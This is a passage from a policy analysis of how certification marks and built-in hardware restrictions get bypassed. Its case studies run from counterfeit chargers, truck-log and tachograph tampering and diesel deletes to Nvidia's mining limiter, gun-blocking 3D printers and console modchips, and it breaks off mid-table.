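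An importer of uncertified drones could copy the ID of a certified model. A buyer who looked it up would find a real approval and test report. She would discover the fraud only if her drone looked different from the one in the approval's photographs, and a good clone would look the same.

### Four hundred fake chargers

UL has tested products that carried forged UL marks. According to UL's *Counterfeit iPhone Adapters* (2016), engineers at UL Canada obtained 400 counterfeit Apple chargers from eight countries, including the United States, China, Thailand and Australia. A charger turns mains electricity into a harmless 5 volts, and the insulation between its input and output protects the user from the mains. The engineers applied a high voltage across this insulation and measured the current that leaked through. Only three of the 400 chargers passed.

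The engineers also ran the chargers at about their normal voltage and measured the current that could flow through someone touching the charger or the phone. Twelve chargers leaked enough current to kill, and twenty-two broke down during this test or as soon as the engineers switched them on. In some chargers, the manufacturer had not properly separated the transformer's two coils and had left out the triple-insulated wire that belongs there.

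UL ran the tests, although Fortune (2016) credited them to Trading Standards, a British consumer watchdog. Others have since quoted the 99% failure rate without explaining the sample. UL picked chargers it already knew to be counterfeit, so the figure does not describe chargers on sale in general. UL also earns its income from certification, but its tests were simple, and they are good evidence that a printed UL mark did not make these chargers any more likely to be safe.

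Over nine months, Apple bought, as an ordinary customer would, well over 100 iPhones, power products and cables that were listed as genuine on Amazon and shipped from Amazon's own warehouses. Almost 90% were fake, according to AppleInsider. Apple was looking for counterfeiters to sue and may have picked suspicious listings, so the share of fakes among all such listings could have been much lower.

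Fake chargers cost as little as a dollar, while a genuine one costs about $19. UL and the police seized 29,000 of them from one distributor in Los Angeles, and Mexican customs officers stopped more than 90,000 in a single shipment.

### When every buyer is an importer

Large seizures are possible only when the fakes are shipped in bulk. When a company imports 10,000 chargers in a container, a customs officer can send a few to a laboratory and hold the rest. The importer has a local address and money to lose. If the same chargers arrive in 10,000 separate parcels, stopping one parcel stops only one charger. The seller is abroad, and the importer is in effect the customer, who paid two euros for the charger.

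The European Commission estimated that 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024, or about 12 million a day. A 2019 EU regulation requires many products, including most electronics, to have a responsible company or representative inside the EU. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, extended this requirement to other consumer goods. It also gives online marketplaces two working days to act when authorities order them to remove a dangerous product. Authorities therefore have a contact in the EU, but that contact may be a small agent who has never seen the product, and authorities must still find the dangerous product before they can act.

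The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by making very large platforms assess and reduce the risk that people will sell illegal goods on them. The European Commission opened a case against Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, in October 2024, and investigators anonymously bought chargers and baby toys as part of it. The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys* reports that a "very high percentage" of the chargers they bought failed basic safety tests. Some toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could suffocate a child. The charger result is too vague to give a failure rate without the number of chargers tested and the method used to select them.

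In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment, which relied on general information about online retail and underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It was only the second fine under the act and the first concerning physical goods, according to TechRadar's *EU hits Temu with $232 million fine over sale of illegal products*. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the 2024 assessment did not reflect its current systems.

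In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to improve. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists the measures, which include a new risk analysis, "reliable metrics" and a study of whether Temu's recommendations spread illegal goods. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so evidence on whether its customers receive fewer dangerous chargers is unlikely before 2027. Three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's product checks and penalties for sellers were ineffective and its content moderation was weak (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

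American courts have disagreed over whether a marketplace is responsible for products that others sell on it. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable, without proof of fault, for a replacement laptop battery that another company had listed and Amazon had stored and shipped. The buyer said the battery had exploded and burned her. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not liable for a remote control whose battery a small child had swallowed, because Amazon had never owned the remote. In July 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission also held Amazon responsible for other sellers' products. It ruled that Amazon was the distributor of more than 400,000 hazardous items it had shipped for them, including hair dryers and carbon monoxide detectors, and so had to help recall them. Amazon sued in March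 2025 to overturn the order.

Liability of this kind would do little for a certified-hardware mandate, because a missing proof check does not injure the buyer. Requiring marketplaces to remove listings would work better. In October 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told Reuters that large American online retailers had taken down several million listings of Chinese electronics that the agency had barred or never authorized. Removal works best when the retailer can recognize the product from the listing, for example by its brand. If sellers only had to enter a certificate number, they could copy one.

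### Laboratories that copy their results

Sellers can get a real approval instead of forging one if a laboratory will skip the testing. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) describes SLG-CPC, a test laboratory in Dongguan, China. The FCC found that 33 FCC IDs had apparently relied on identical SLG-CPC reports, often for completely different products. The laboratory admitted copying data between reports and blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures". In June 2026 the FCC began proceedings to withdraw its recognition of the laboratory.

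Anyone who looked up those 33 products would have found them in the official database, and the certification bodies had received the reports and approved them. The fraud came to light because SLG-CPC's reports were identical. A laboratory that invented slightly different numbers for each product would be much harder to catch, since the agency would have to buy the products in shops and test them again.

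Most of the FCC's actions against laboratories have concerned who owns them. In May 2025 it adopted rules to exclude laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control, and that September it moved against seven with ties to the Chinese government (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Withdraws Recognition from Chinese Labs*, 2025). By June 2026 it had refused or withdrawn recognition from 23 laboratories. These included a joint venture of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, and by February 2026 the agency had also started proceedings against UL-CCIC, in which UL is a partner (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’*, 2026).

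In November 2026 the FCC removed a Shenzhen laboratory of the Swiss company SGS from its device testing program because a Chinese state company owned 15% of the laboratory, more than the rules allow. The laboratory replied that SGS appointed seven of its ten directors and chose its manager (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*). The dispute was only about ownership, and the FCC will still accept measurements the laboratory made before November 13.

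On October 29, 2026, the FCC voted to bar all laboratories in China, and in other countries that do not accept American test results, from testing US electronics starting in December 2028. Carr said that 82% of devices were tested in China in 2025 and about 4% in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*. Cost is one reason so many devices are tested in China. Thubron's *The FCC wants to ban Chinese labs from certifying electronics* lists prices for basic tests of $400 to $1,300 in China and $3,000 to $4,000 in the United States. Trade groups had objected that a ban would needlessly reduce the world's testing capacity (Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025)).

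Carr's main argument for the ban is security, since laboratories see confidential details of products months before they go on sale. The ban could also remove some dishonest laboratories, but manufacturers everywhere choose and pay the laboratory that tests their products, so a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. An order the FCC (2026) adopted in April addresses this problem more directly. It aims to improve checks on products already on sale and gives people in the industry a confidential way to report violations.

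### Truck logs that drivers can edit by telephone

American law limits how long truck drivers may work without rest. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) required most drivers who kept records of their hours to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. The requirement took effect in December 2017. Of the cases in this section, this rule comes closest to a certified-hardware mandate, though the device cannot stop the truck.

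Companies put their own devices on the FMCSA's official list by certifying, "under penalty of perjury", that they had tested them sufficiently. The agency borrowed this approach from car safety rules, and an official admitted that it lacked the staff and money to test every device in the field, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA standing up vetting process for ELD certifications* (2016). The Ohio Trucking Association objected that trucking companies might unknowingly buy a noncompliant device from the government's list.

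Some truck companies wanted noncompliant electronic logging devices (ELDs), and certain vendors were phoning them to offer help in cheating the hours-of-service rules, according to CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze*. In a government video described in Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown*, a driver calls a support line and gets a new 14-hour shift on his device within seconds. Officials also found that vendors had uploaded false logs while an officer was inspecting the truck, and had shortened driving times so much that trucks appeared to travel at 130 miles an hour.

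Self-certification may work better for cars because car makers are large companies with a reputation to lose, and their customers want the brakes to work. FreightWaves' *79 ELDs revoked since January. 12 more just hit the list* (2026) describes some logging-device vendors as "registered to a single person in a strip mall". If the agency revokes a vendor's device, the owner can register another.

The FMCSA removed 38 devices from its list in 2025 and another 60 in about the first ten months of 2026. In November 2026, it removed 121 at once, more than a tenth of the roughly 1,050 on the list in May. Manufacturers withdrew 12 more. The agency reinstated one of the 121 less than a week later, according to Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026). Truck companies have until January 12, 2027 to replace the others, and their drivers may use paper logs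 until then.

These removals mostly punish the customer, who has to buy another device, while the vendor keeps the money. Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) points out that vendors often sell the same software under several brand names, so the agency may remove one brand and leave the others on the list.

In December 2025 the FMCSA began checking vendors' contact details, specifications and photographs before listing a device, and comparing each application with devices it had already removed. It still did not require independent testing, which Canada requires (Wiseman (2025), in *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*). The American Trucking Associations, which represents truck companies, wants independent certifiers, regular reviews of approved devices and proof that each vendor has a real presence in the United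 States, according to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*. Independent certifiers would make it harder to list a useless device, but a vendor could still offer the editing service after approval, and the certifier could be another SLG-CPC.

The government also plans to keep exempting trucks with engines made before 2000, so drivers can legally avoid the device by driving one. Drone owners could similarly avoid a mandate that exempted older drones.

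### Forged certificates in South Korea's reactors

Forged paperwork got through for about ten years in South Korea's nuclear industry, even though nuclear power is far more tightly regulated than trucking. Parts for the country's 23 reactors needed a warranty from one of 12 international organizations that the government recognized, according to Power Magazine. In November 2012 the government announced that eight suppliers had forged about 60 certificates for 7,682 parts delivered since 2003 (World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*).

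The parts were worth only $750,000 in total, less than $100 each. More than 5,200 of them had gone into five reactors, and the government shut down two of those reactors while workers replaced the parts. The minister responsible said there was no danger of a radiation leak because the parts had no direct link to safety (UPI (2012)). Regulators let both reactors restart around the turn of the year.

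A more serious case followed in 2013. After a tip-off in April, investigators found false test results for control cables, which carry signals to safety systems in an accident. The cables had failed their tests, according to Fox News. They were in six reactors, some still under construction. In May, two reactors were ordered to stop and two more could not start, which left 10 of the country's 23 reactors offline and raised the possibility of summer blackouts (Kim (2013), in the *Korea Times*). The last of the stopped reactors did not get permission to restart until January 2014.

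World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal* reports that the government then found 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents for 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 for eight others. WISE International (2017), an antinuclear group, cites a total of 2,114 from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, so the number depends on what one counts. About 1% of the documents were forged, so an inspector who checked 50 of them at random would have found no forgeries about 60% of the time.

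Prosecutors indicted about 100 people, including suppliers, certifiers and a former chief executive of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state company that runs the reactors. In 2020 the country's Supreme Court upheld an award of 13.5 billion won against the cable maker JS Cable and other companies, but rejected the operator's claim over the delay to two new reactors (Asia Business Daily's *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts*).

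The two frauds needed different checks. In the 2012 case, the suppliers forged the certificates, so the operator could have exposed the forgeries by asking the organizations named on them. In the cable case, JS Cable had colluded with the testing firms, which would presumably have vouched for the falsified reports, so the operator would have had to retest the cable.

### What a mark or certificate can prove

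A customs officer who opens a box of drone controllers with a certification mark cannot conclude from the mark alone that a particular controller performs the proof check.

1. Somebody entitled to award the mark did so. A public register can settle this if she looks up the number, and an open register costs little to run.
2. The approval belongs to this model. Photographs and specifications in the register help, but a clone may match them.
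3. The laboratory tested the sample honestly. The register cannot establish this, as the 33 FCC IDs show, so the regulator has to retest some products itself.
4. This controller still works like the sample. Factory inspections make that more likely when the controller is new, but the owner may later change the software, as the logging-device vendors did for truck drivers.

A printed mark alone does not answer even the first question. Marks that are hard to copy would help with the first and perhaps the second, but even a perfect mark is misleading on a badly tested controller. The officer can bypass all four questions by sending the controller an invalid permit and watching whether the motors start. This tests only one controller, however, and it could miss a trick like the support line, which changes the device's behavior only when somebody calls.

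Marks give honest shops something easy to check, and they make prosecution simpler. A trader who prints a false mark on a board commits a fraud that police already know how to investigate, which is how UL got 29,000 chargers off the market in Los Angeles. But sellers did not have to deceive the truck companies that bought editable logs, because those companies only needed the device to be on the list.

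## Why owners seek out uncertified devices

People who buy fake chargers usually wanted real ones, so better labels help them. But drone owners who want to fly higher than the rules allow are looking for controllers without the proof check, and a reliable certification mark would only help them avoid certified ones.

### The owner's choice

An owner who considers only his own costs and benefits will bypass the check when

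*G* > *C* + *p* × *F* + *S*

- *G* is what he gains from a device without the restriction.
- *C* is the price of the bypass, including his time and the risk of ruining the device.
- *p* is the chance that somebody catches him, and *F* is the penalty if they do.
- *S* is the value of the services he loses, such as insurance, software updates or a docking station that refuses uncertified drones.

Many people obey rules they could profitably break, so the formula overstates how many will cheat, but it does show what a regulator can change. More inspections raise *p*, higher fines raise *F*, and a relying party that turns away uncertified devices raises *S*. A regulator can also reduce *G* by making the certified device less of a nuisance.

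Figures for most of these terms are available for European trucks. Trucks over 3.5 tonnes must carry a *tachograph*, the counterpart of the American logging device, which records when the driver drives and rests. A haulage company gains from a false record because its drivers can work longer than the law allows. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011), staff costs make up 30 to 40% of a haulage company's operating costs. EU countries had to check at least 3% of drivers' working days. Fines for the most serious offenses ranged from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland.

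Suppose a truck costs a round €500 a day to run, of which staff account for €150 to €200. If a false record lets the driver do a fifth more work for the same pay, the company gains about €30 to €40 a day, and the cheapest bypass costs almost nothing per day. With a 3% chance that a falsified day is checked, and assuming inspectors recognize the fraud whenever they check, the expected fine is €1.75 in Malta, where the fine is €58.23, and €150 in Germany, where it is €5,000. Cheating is therefore profitable in Malta but not in Germany. It would be profitable in Germany too if inspectors recognized fewer than about one in four of the frauds they checked.

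This example leaves out *S*, which could be large if police kept the truck off the road, but only 15 of the 27 member states explicitly allowed that. The example also assumes that the person who gains from cheating is the one punished. In some countries, the law punished a driver even if he cheated because his employer told him to. Those countries had no general criminal liability for companies, so the company could keep the gain while the driver bore the risk.

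### Tachographs

The EU has required a digital tachograph in new trucks since May 2006. A motion sensor sends an encrypted signal to a unit in the cab, which stores the record and copies it to the driver's smart card. Supporters expected this to end decades of tampering with paper records. In 1998, the British trade magazine Commercial Motor had reported a warning from the security researcher Ross Anderson that a tamper-proof system was not possible with the card technology of the time. The magazine's *Tampering with evidence* (2010) reported that drivers were using magnets to interfere with the new device.

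The encryption protected the sensor's message, but the magnet disturbed the measurement before the sensor encrypted it. The unit in the cab could therefore receive a properly encrypted message that a moving truck was standing still. A drone's proof check would have the same weakness if it relied on a height sensor whose readings the owner could falsify.

European police organizations told the European Commission that magnets and similar devices accounted for about 30% of tachograph offenses. About 40% involved driver cards. Drivers reported their cards lost to get extra ones, or borrowed cards from people who did not need them. In both cases the card was genuine, so checking its authenticity would not have exposed the fraud.

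Inspectors found about 300,000 tachograph offenses in nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008, or roughly 3%. British authorities reported rates of 10 to 20% in their own checks. Inspectors tend to stop suspicious trucks, which pushes these rates up, but they also miss well-hidden tampering. Downloading the tachograph's full record took 15 to 60 minutes, compared with one to five for the driver's card, so inspectors often read only the card.

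Regular workshop inspections were supposed to catch tampering that roadside checks missed. Workshops calibrate tachographs and attach the seals that should reveal tampering, but fake seals were easy to buy online. The Commission also cited an estimate that about 30% of the workshops that had serviced the older paper tachographs had been involved in fraud. National authorities tried to exclude these workshops from the digital system, but some transport companies owned the workshops that calibrated their own trucks. Dutch inspectors sometimes responded by ordering a second calibration immediately after the first. Periodic inspection can therefore raise the chance of catching an owner only if somebody also checks the workshops.

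The EU has redesigned the device twice. Rules adopted in 2009 required better resistance to magnets and a second, independent source of information about the truck's motion. Legislation in 2014 introduced the *smart tachograph*, which records the truck's position by satellite at certain points in the working day. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), it can also send inspectors a wireless warning of possible tampering, so that they can choose which trucks to stop. The new specifications are hundreds of pages long, according to Baldini, Sportiello and colleagues (2018), who worked on the design.

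Trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving* reports that Spanish police still find drivers using magnets on tachographs, although modern devices are harder to manipulate. During the first redesign, a manager at the manufacturer Stoneridge had told Commercial Motor that the new units would be magnet-proof. In the latest Spanish case, police also brought allegations against the haulage company's manager, and Spanish courts can treat such tampering as forgery, which can lead to prison. Nobody can say how much the redesign reduced fraud, because the Commission had no reliable historical figures for comparison.

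### Diesel trucks

American diesel pickup trucks have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and software that monitors them. Some owners remove the equipment and load new software that keeps the engine running without warning lights, a modification known as a *delete*. The Clean Air Act forbids deletes, as well as making, selling or installing products meant for them.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the number of deletes from sales records it had obtained in its investigations. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners had removed all the emission controls from more than 550,000 heavier pickups over the previous decade, about 15% of those originally certified with controls. The agency assumed that each piece of delete software it counted went into one truck, which was reasonable because sellers usually locked their software to a single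 vehicle's identification number.

The estimate includes some extrapolated sales, and an owner who bought two products for the same truck would be counted twice. But the EPA had no data for another 12 product lines and left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the equipment in place. The agency warned that it was describing its own cases, not estimating tampering nationwide. Even so, the sales records show that deletes were common. In tests, the altered trucks emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as before.

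Some owners wanted to avoid the cost and lost time of maintaining the controls. Others wanted more power or better fuel economy, or liked to customize their trucks. About half the deletes happened within the truck's first three years, so worn-out equipment probably does not explain most of them.

Federal law allowed a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for an individual who tampered with a truck, so an owner with a 1% chance of paying the maximum would have faced an expected penalty of about $48. The real chance of a federal fine was probably lower, because the EPA concentrated on makers, sellers and repair shops and looked to the states to deal with owners. This was a sensible use of a small staff, since the estimate of 550,000 tampered trucks rests on products from only 28 manufacturers, and investigating those companies is much easier than finding the trucks.

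By late 2020 the EPA had settled more than 70 civil cases involving over a million illegal products. Federal prosecutors also brought criminal cases, some of which ended in prison sentences for shop owners or six- or seven-figure fines, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

In January 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ended criminal prosecutions over vehicle emissions defeat devices (Guillén (2026), *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*). CBS News found that prosecutors in his own department had obtained several of the pending indictments in 2025. The Justice Department wanted to avoid "overcriminalization" of environmental law and said it would still bring civil cases when appropriate, according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting*. In March, a federal court released Rudy's Performance Parts, a convicted seller, from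 probation and its unpaid criminal fines. The government did not oppose the request, according to the company's law firm, Sidley (2026).

It is hard to tell whether punishing sellers reduced demand. CBS still described a "robust black market" in its report on the change of policy, so years of prosecutions had not ended the trade. But prosecutions may have raised prices or discouraged cautious repair shops, and the EPA's estimate does not cover sales after 2019. A rise in sales now that sellers no longer risk prison would be better evidence that the threat had worked.

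The delete software also makes periodic inspections less effective. A state inspector who reads the truck's diagnostic system may find no fault, because the software that runs the engine has suppressed the fault codes. An inspector who measured the exhaust or looked underneath the truck would be much harder to fool. For the same reason, a drone's attestation is reliable only if the owner cannot rewrite the software that produces it.

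### Nvidia's mining limiter

Some restrictions come from the manufacturer rather than the law. In early 2021, Ethereum cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of graphics cards, leaving few for video gamers. Miners earn money by using the cards to guess answers to a mathematical puzzle. Nvidia built a limiter into its RTX 3060 card that roughly halved the guessing speed when the card detected mining. It hoped miners would leave the cards to gamers, and soon added the limiter to most of its other new models.

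Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the driver software, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the RTX 3060's hash rate limiter. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* gives the card's speed as 40 to 45 MH/s without the limiter and 20 to 25 MH/s with it. Nvidia accidentally released a development driver that did not apply the limit, and testers who installed it on an unmodified RTX 3060 got more than 41 MH/s (bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver*). The handshake did not block the driver because it was genuine Nvidia software.

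Nvidia withdrew the driver, but the makers of mining programs kept trying to bypass the limiter. They reached about 70% of full speed in 2021, and nine months later the mining company NiceHash reached 100% on most cards, according to KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. The speed of an RTX 3080 Ti rose from about 85–88 MH/s to 117 MH/s (PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*), so its owner could earn about a third more by changing programs. Within weeks, NiceHash had also brought the two remaining models to about 90% of full speed (Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, 2022).

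Miners gained from bypassing the limiter, with almost no risk or effort. No law required the limiter, so they faced no fine, and one group of programmers had already done the difficult work. When a bypass is only software, the effort of using it hardly depends on how hard it was to find. Before the full bypass was available, miners could also avoid the limiter by buying older cards without it, which often sold for a premium, according to Notebookcheck. A mandate that exempted old equipment would probably create a similar premium.

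Nvidia had also offered cards designed only for mining. These were less attractive because they had no obvious resale value, as PC Gamer's *RTX 3080 12GB and RTX 3050 crypto mining limiters unlocked* pointed out. A miner who bought a gaming card could later sell it to a gamer.

Demand for the bypass disappeared because Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining in September 2022, which suddenly made a faster mining card worth much less. Nothing Nvidia did caused the drop in demand.

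Nvidia's limiter was a weaker design than a proof check. It had to detect one unwanted activity among everything a graphics card does, and it slowed the card rather than stopping it. A chip that ran only approved programs would not need to identify what an unapproved program was doing. But either design would fail if an official release left out the check.

### Gun-blocking 3D printers

New York and California passed laws in 2026 that could require 3D printers to refuse to make guns. Like Nvidia's limiter, the printer would have to recognize a forbidden job among ordinary ones. A 3D printer builds objects in layers from a digital design, and people can download designs for guns that carry no serial number. In 2023 American police reported to the federal government almost 27,500 privately made guns from crimes, up from about 1,600 six years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In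 California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). The federal report did not include a count of those made with 3D printers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 3D-printed guns on May 27 (*As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026)). It would require 3D printers to compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse any that are too similar. A group of experts must recommend standards within a year of its first meeting. The requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the experts decide that the technology is not ready.

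Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 2047 on September 26. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires nothing until ASTM International, a private standards organization, publishes a standard for the technology.

1. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice checks every three months for a standard.
2. If there is one, and it shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum requirements.
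3. One year after that, it becomes illegal to sell a printer that does not meet them.

If the department found a standard at its first check and used all 24 months, the ban would begin in mid-2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department may stop looking.

AB 2047 started out much closer to a certified-hardware mandate. An early version had the state certify the detection software, with the power to revoke approval. The June version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), made manufacturers attest that they had tested each model and had shops consult a public list. Sellers would have risked civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and disabling the technology in order to make guns would have been a crime. The final law drops the list, the penalties and the new crime, and lets the department decide whether manufacturers must certify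 their own printers. Making a gun on a 3D printer without a license remains illegal in California, but an owner who only replaces the printer's software does not violate AB 2047.

The law also exempts existing printers, according to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026). The California Rifle & Pistol Association, which opposed the bill, predicted that criminals would buy printers in other states or alter the files. Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored it, replied that police often find teenagers making guns at home, and that the technology to stop them already exists. A simple block might well deter a curious teenager, even if it did little against a professional dealer who could buy an unrestricted printer.

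Many of the objections come from people with no interest in guns. Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the bill "censorware". The group feared that manufacturers would lock out open-source printer software such as Marlin and Klipper, and that printers would send customers' designs to remote computers for inspection. An inventor with an unpatented design has good reason to object to that inspection.

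Printers may also refuse harmless jobs, because gun parts can resemble ordinary mechanical parts. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches all of those but wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It would stop about 100 ordinary jobs for every gun part. The June version would have required standards for both missed gun parts and wrongly refused jobs, while the final law leaves the details to the department.

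A printer could require a signed approval for every file instead of guessing, which would be a true proof check. But hobbyists print their own designs, so somebody would have to approve each new bracket or toy. A drone authority has an easier job because it can check every flight plan against the same height limits and closed airspace.

### When the restriction annoys honest owners

False refusals would give even a law-abiding owner a reason to want a bypass. The restrictions on diesel trucks and tachographs also burden people who don't want to pollute or drive for too long. A farmer loses working time when an exhaust filter problem puts a truck in the repair shop. The European Commission put the administrative cost of the driving-time rules at €2.7 billion, or about €2,900 for each of the roughly 930,000 transport operators that used tachographs. Console owners who wanted to run their own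 programs, and buyers who distrust controls built into AI chips, have raised similar complaints.

These complaints are a practical problem for regulators as well as a matter of fairness. If thousands of honest printer owners want software that stops false refusals, programmers will write it and shops may sell it openly. Someone who wants to print guns can then use the same software, and he is harder to identify because so many honest owners use it too.

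Making certified devices less burdensome helps only with owners who object to the burden. The EU's 2009 changes to the tachograph made it easier to use and were expected to save €234.5 million a year in administrative costs. They gave haulage companies less reason to resent the device, but a driver who wanted to exceed the legal hours still gained as much from tampering with it using a magnet. Cheaper and more reliable exhaust filters would satisfy a farmer who objects to the expense and breakdowns, but not an owner who wants more horsepower. The EPA did not record how many owners had each motive, so nobody knows how many would have kept better filters.

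## Modchips and the defeat of signature checks in game consoles

A video game console, such as Sony's PlayStation or Nintendo's Switch, is a computer that checks each program before running it and runs only software its maker has approved. This makes it the closest mass-market equivalent of a device with a proof check. Console makers want the check because they earn money from games, both their own and other studios'. Many owners don't want it, usually because they would like to play copied games for free, and since the 1990s a trade has grown up to help them get around it.

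### How a console checks a game

Modern consoles use *signed start-up*, also called secure boot.

1. When the owner presses the power button, the processor runs a short program that the factory built permanently into the chip.
2. That program uses the maker's public key to check the signature on the next program, and starts it only if the signature is valid.
3. The second program checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks each game.

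If anyone changes the software after the first stage, the signature no longer matches and the console stops. Nothing checks the first program, and because it is permanent, the maker cannot fix a mistake in it once the console is sold.

A signature cannot show whether the customer paid for a game, because an exact copy of a signed game includes the signature. The console therefore has to check the disc or cartridge as well. For the first PlayStation, Sony put an access code on each disc in a form that ordinary CD burners could not reproduce, and the console refused any disc without the code, as the High Court of Australia describes in *Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005). Nintendo similarly paired a code on each game with a recognition system in its Wii and handheld DS consoles.

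### What an added chip does

A *modchip* is a small circuit that an owner or repairer adds to a console's main board to get past its checks without breaking the maker's cryptography. Some modchips supply the response the console checks for, such as the code missing from a burned PlayStation disc. Others disturb the processor while it checks a signature, so that it continues as if the signature were valid. The console otherwise works as before and can still play games the owner bought.

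The MIG Switch, a recent product for Nintendo's consoles, requires no soldering. *Switch-Piraterie* (Frank, 2026) describes it as a card shaped like a Switch game that holds copied games on a memory card. A companion device, the MIG Dumper, reads the data from original cartridges. The console stays unaltered, so an inspector who opened it would find nothing wrong. In the drone example, the equivalent would be a device that plugs into the certified controller and feeds it someone else's permit.

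The method also works in network equipment like the fake Cisco devices that Onur Aksoy sold. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020), a study for the security company F-Secure, found that one of two counterfeit switches bypassed its start-up check through an undocumented flaw in a security component. Neither switch appeared to contain a back door.

### From one-man shops to Team Xecuter

Some early modchip sellers were very small. Sony could prove that Eddy Stevens, an Australian, sold and fitted PlayStation chips three times in 2001. He also sold copied games. Larger suppliers soon followed. When an Australian appeal court ruled against Stevens in July 2003, a manufacturer of chips for Microsoft's Xbox suspended its sales (Hear Ye's *Some Modchips Illegal Again* (2003)). By October 2005, American courts had jailed at least two men for installing modchips (b2fxxx's *Aussie High Court rule in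 Playstation2 mod chip case* (2005)).

The best-documented business is Team Xecuter, which had been active since 2001, according to Siliconera's *Two Members of Video Game Piracy Group Team Xecuter Arrested*. Prosecutors described a group of more than a dozen people around the world. Developers looked for weaknesses in consoles and designed the devices, suppliers manufactured them, web designers built the shops, and resellers handled local sales. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two members of notorious videogame piracy group “Team Xecuter” in custody* lists its brands between 2013 and 2020, including Gateway 3DS, TrueBlue Mini and the SX series for the Switch. Some of the devices came with pirated games already loaded. To play pirated games on SX OS, the group's replacement operating system, customers also had to buy a license from the group.

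Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic, ran the group's websites and answered customers' questions. Police arrested him in September 2020, and he pleaded guilty to two felonies the following year. Prosecutors wanted five years in prison as a warning to others. His lawyers asked for 19 months, arguing that he was not the mastermind and that other people had made the large profits, according to TorrentFreak (2022). The judge gave him 40 months in February 2022. Bowser also agreed to pay Nintendo $10 million to settle its civil suit and $4.5 million in restitution, as Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes* reports.

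Prosecutors had charged two other men as leaders, Max Louarn of France and Yuanning Chen of Shenzhen. Neither was in American custody when the judge sentenced Bowser, although police abroad had arrested Louarn in 2020. The longest sentence in the case so far had therefore gone to the man who handled customers, while the engineers who knew how to defeat the next console were harder for prosecutors to reach.

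Nintendo has also sued resellers. UberChips, a website that sold Team Xecuter's hardware, agreed to pay $2 million in 2020 (Engadget's *US arrests two members of console hacking group Team Xecuter*). Ryan Daly, an American who traded as Modded Hardware, accepted a judgment for the same amount in September 2025. Nintendo had accused him of selling modified consoles with pirated games installed and of modifying consoles that customers mailed to him, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wins $2 Million settlement against Switch modchip seller*. He had promised to stop but continued. The judgment also bars him from reverse-engineering Nintendo's systems or linking to related material (Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo secures $2 million settlement against Switch modder*).

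### How long the checks lasted

Court records and news reports give the latest possible date for the defeat of each console's signature checks. The actual date may be much earlier, since a company usually sues only after a modchip has been on sale for some time.

| Console | First sold | Evidence of a bypass | The check held for at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation | December 1994 | Stevens sold a modchip in April 2001 | About six years |
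| Xbox | November 2001 | A modchip maker suspended sales in July 2003 | 20 months |
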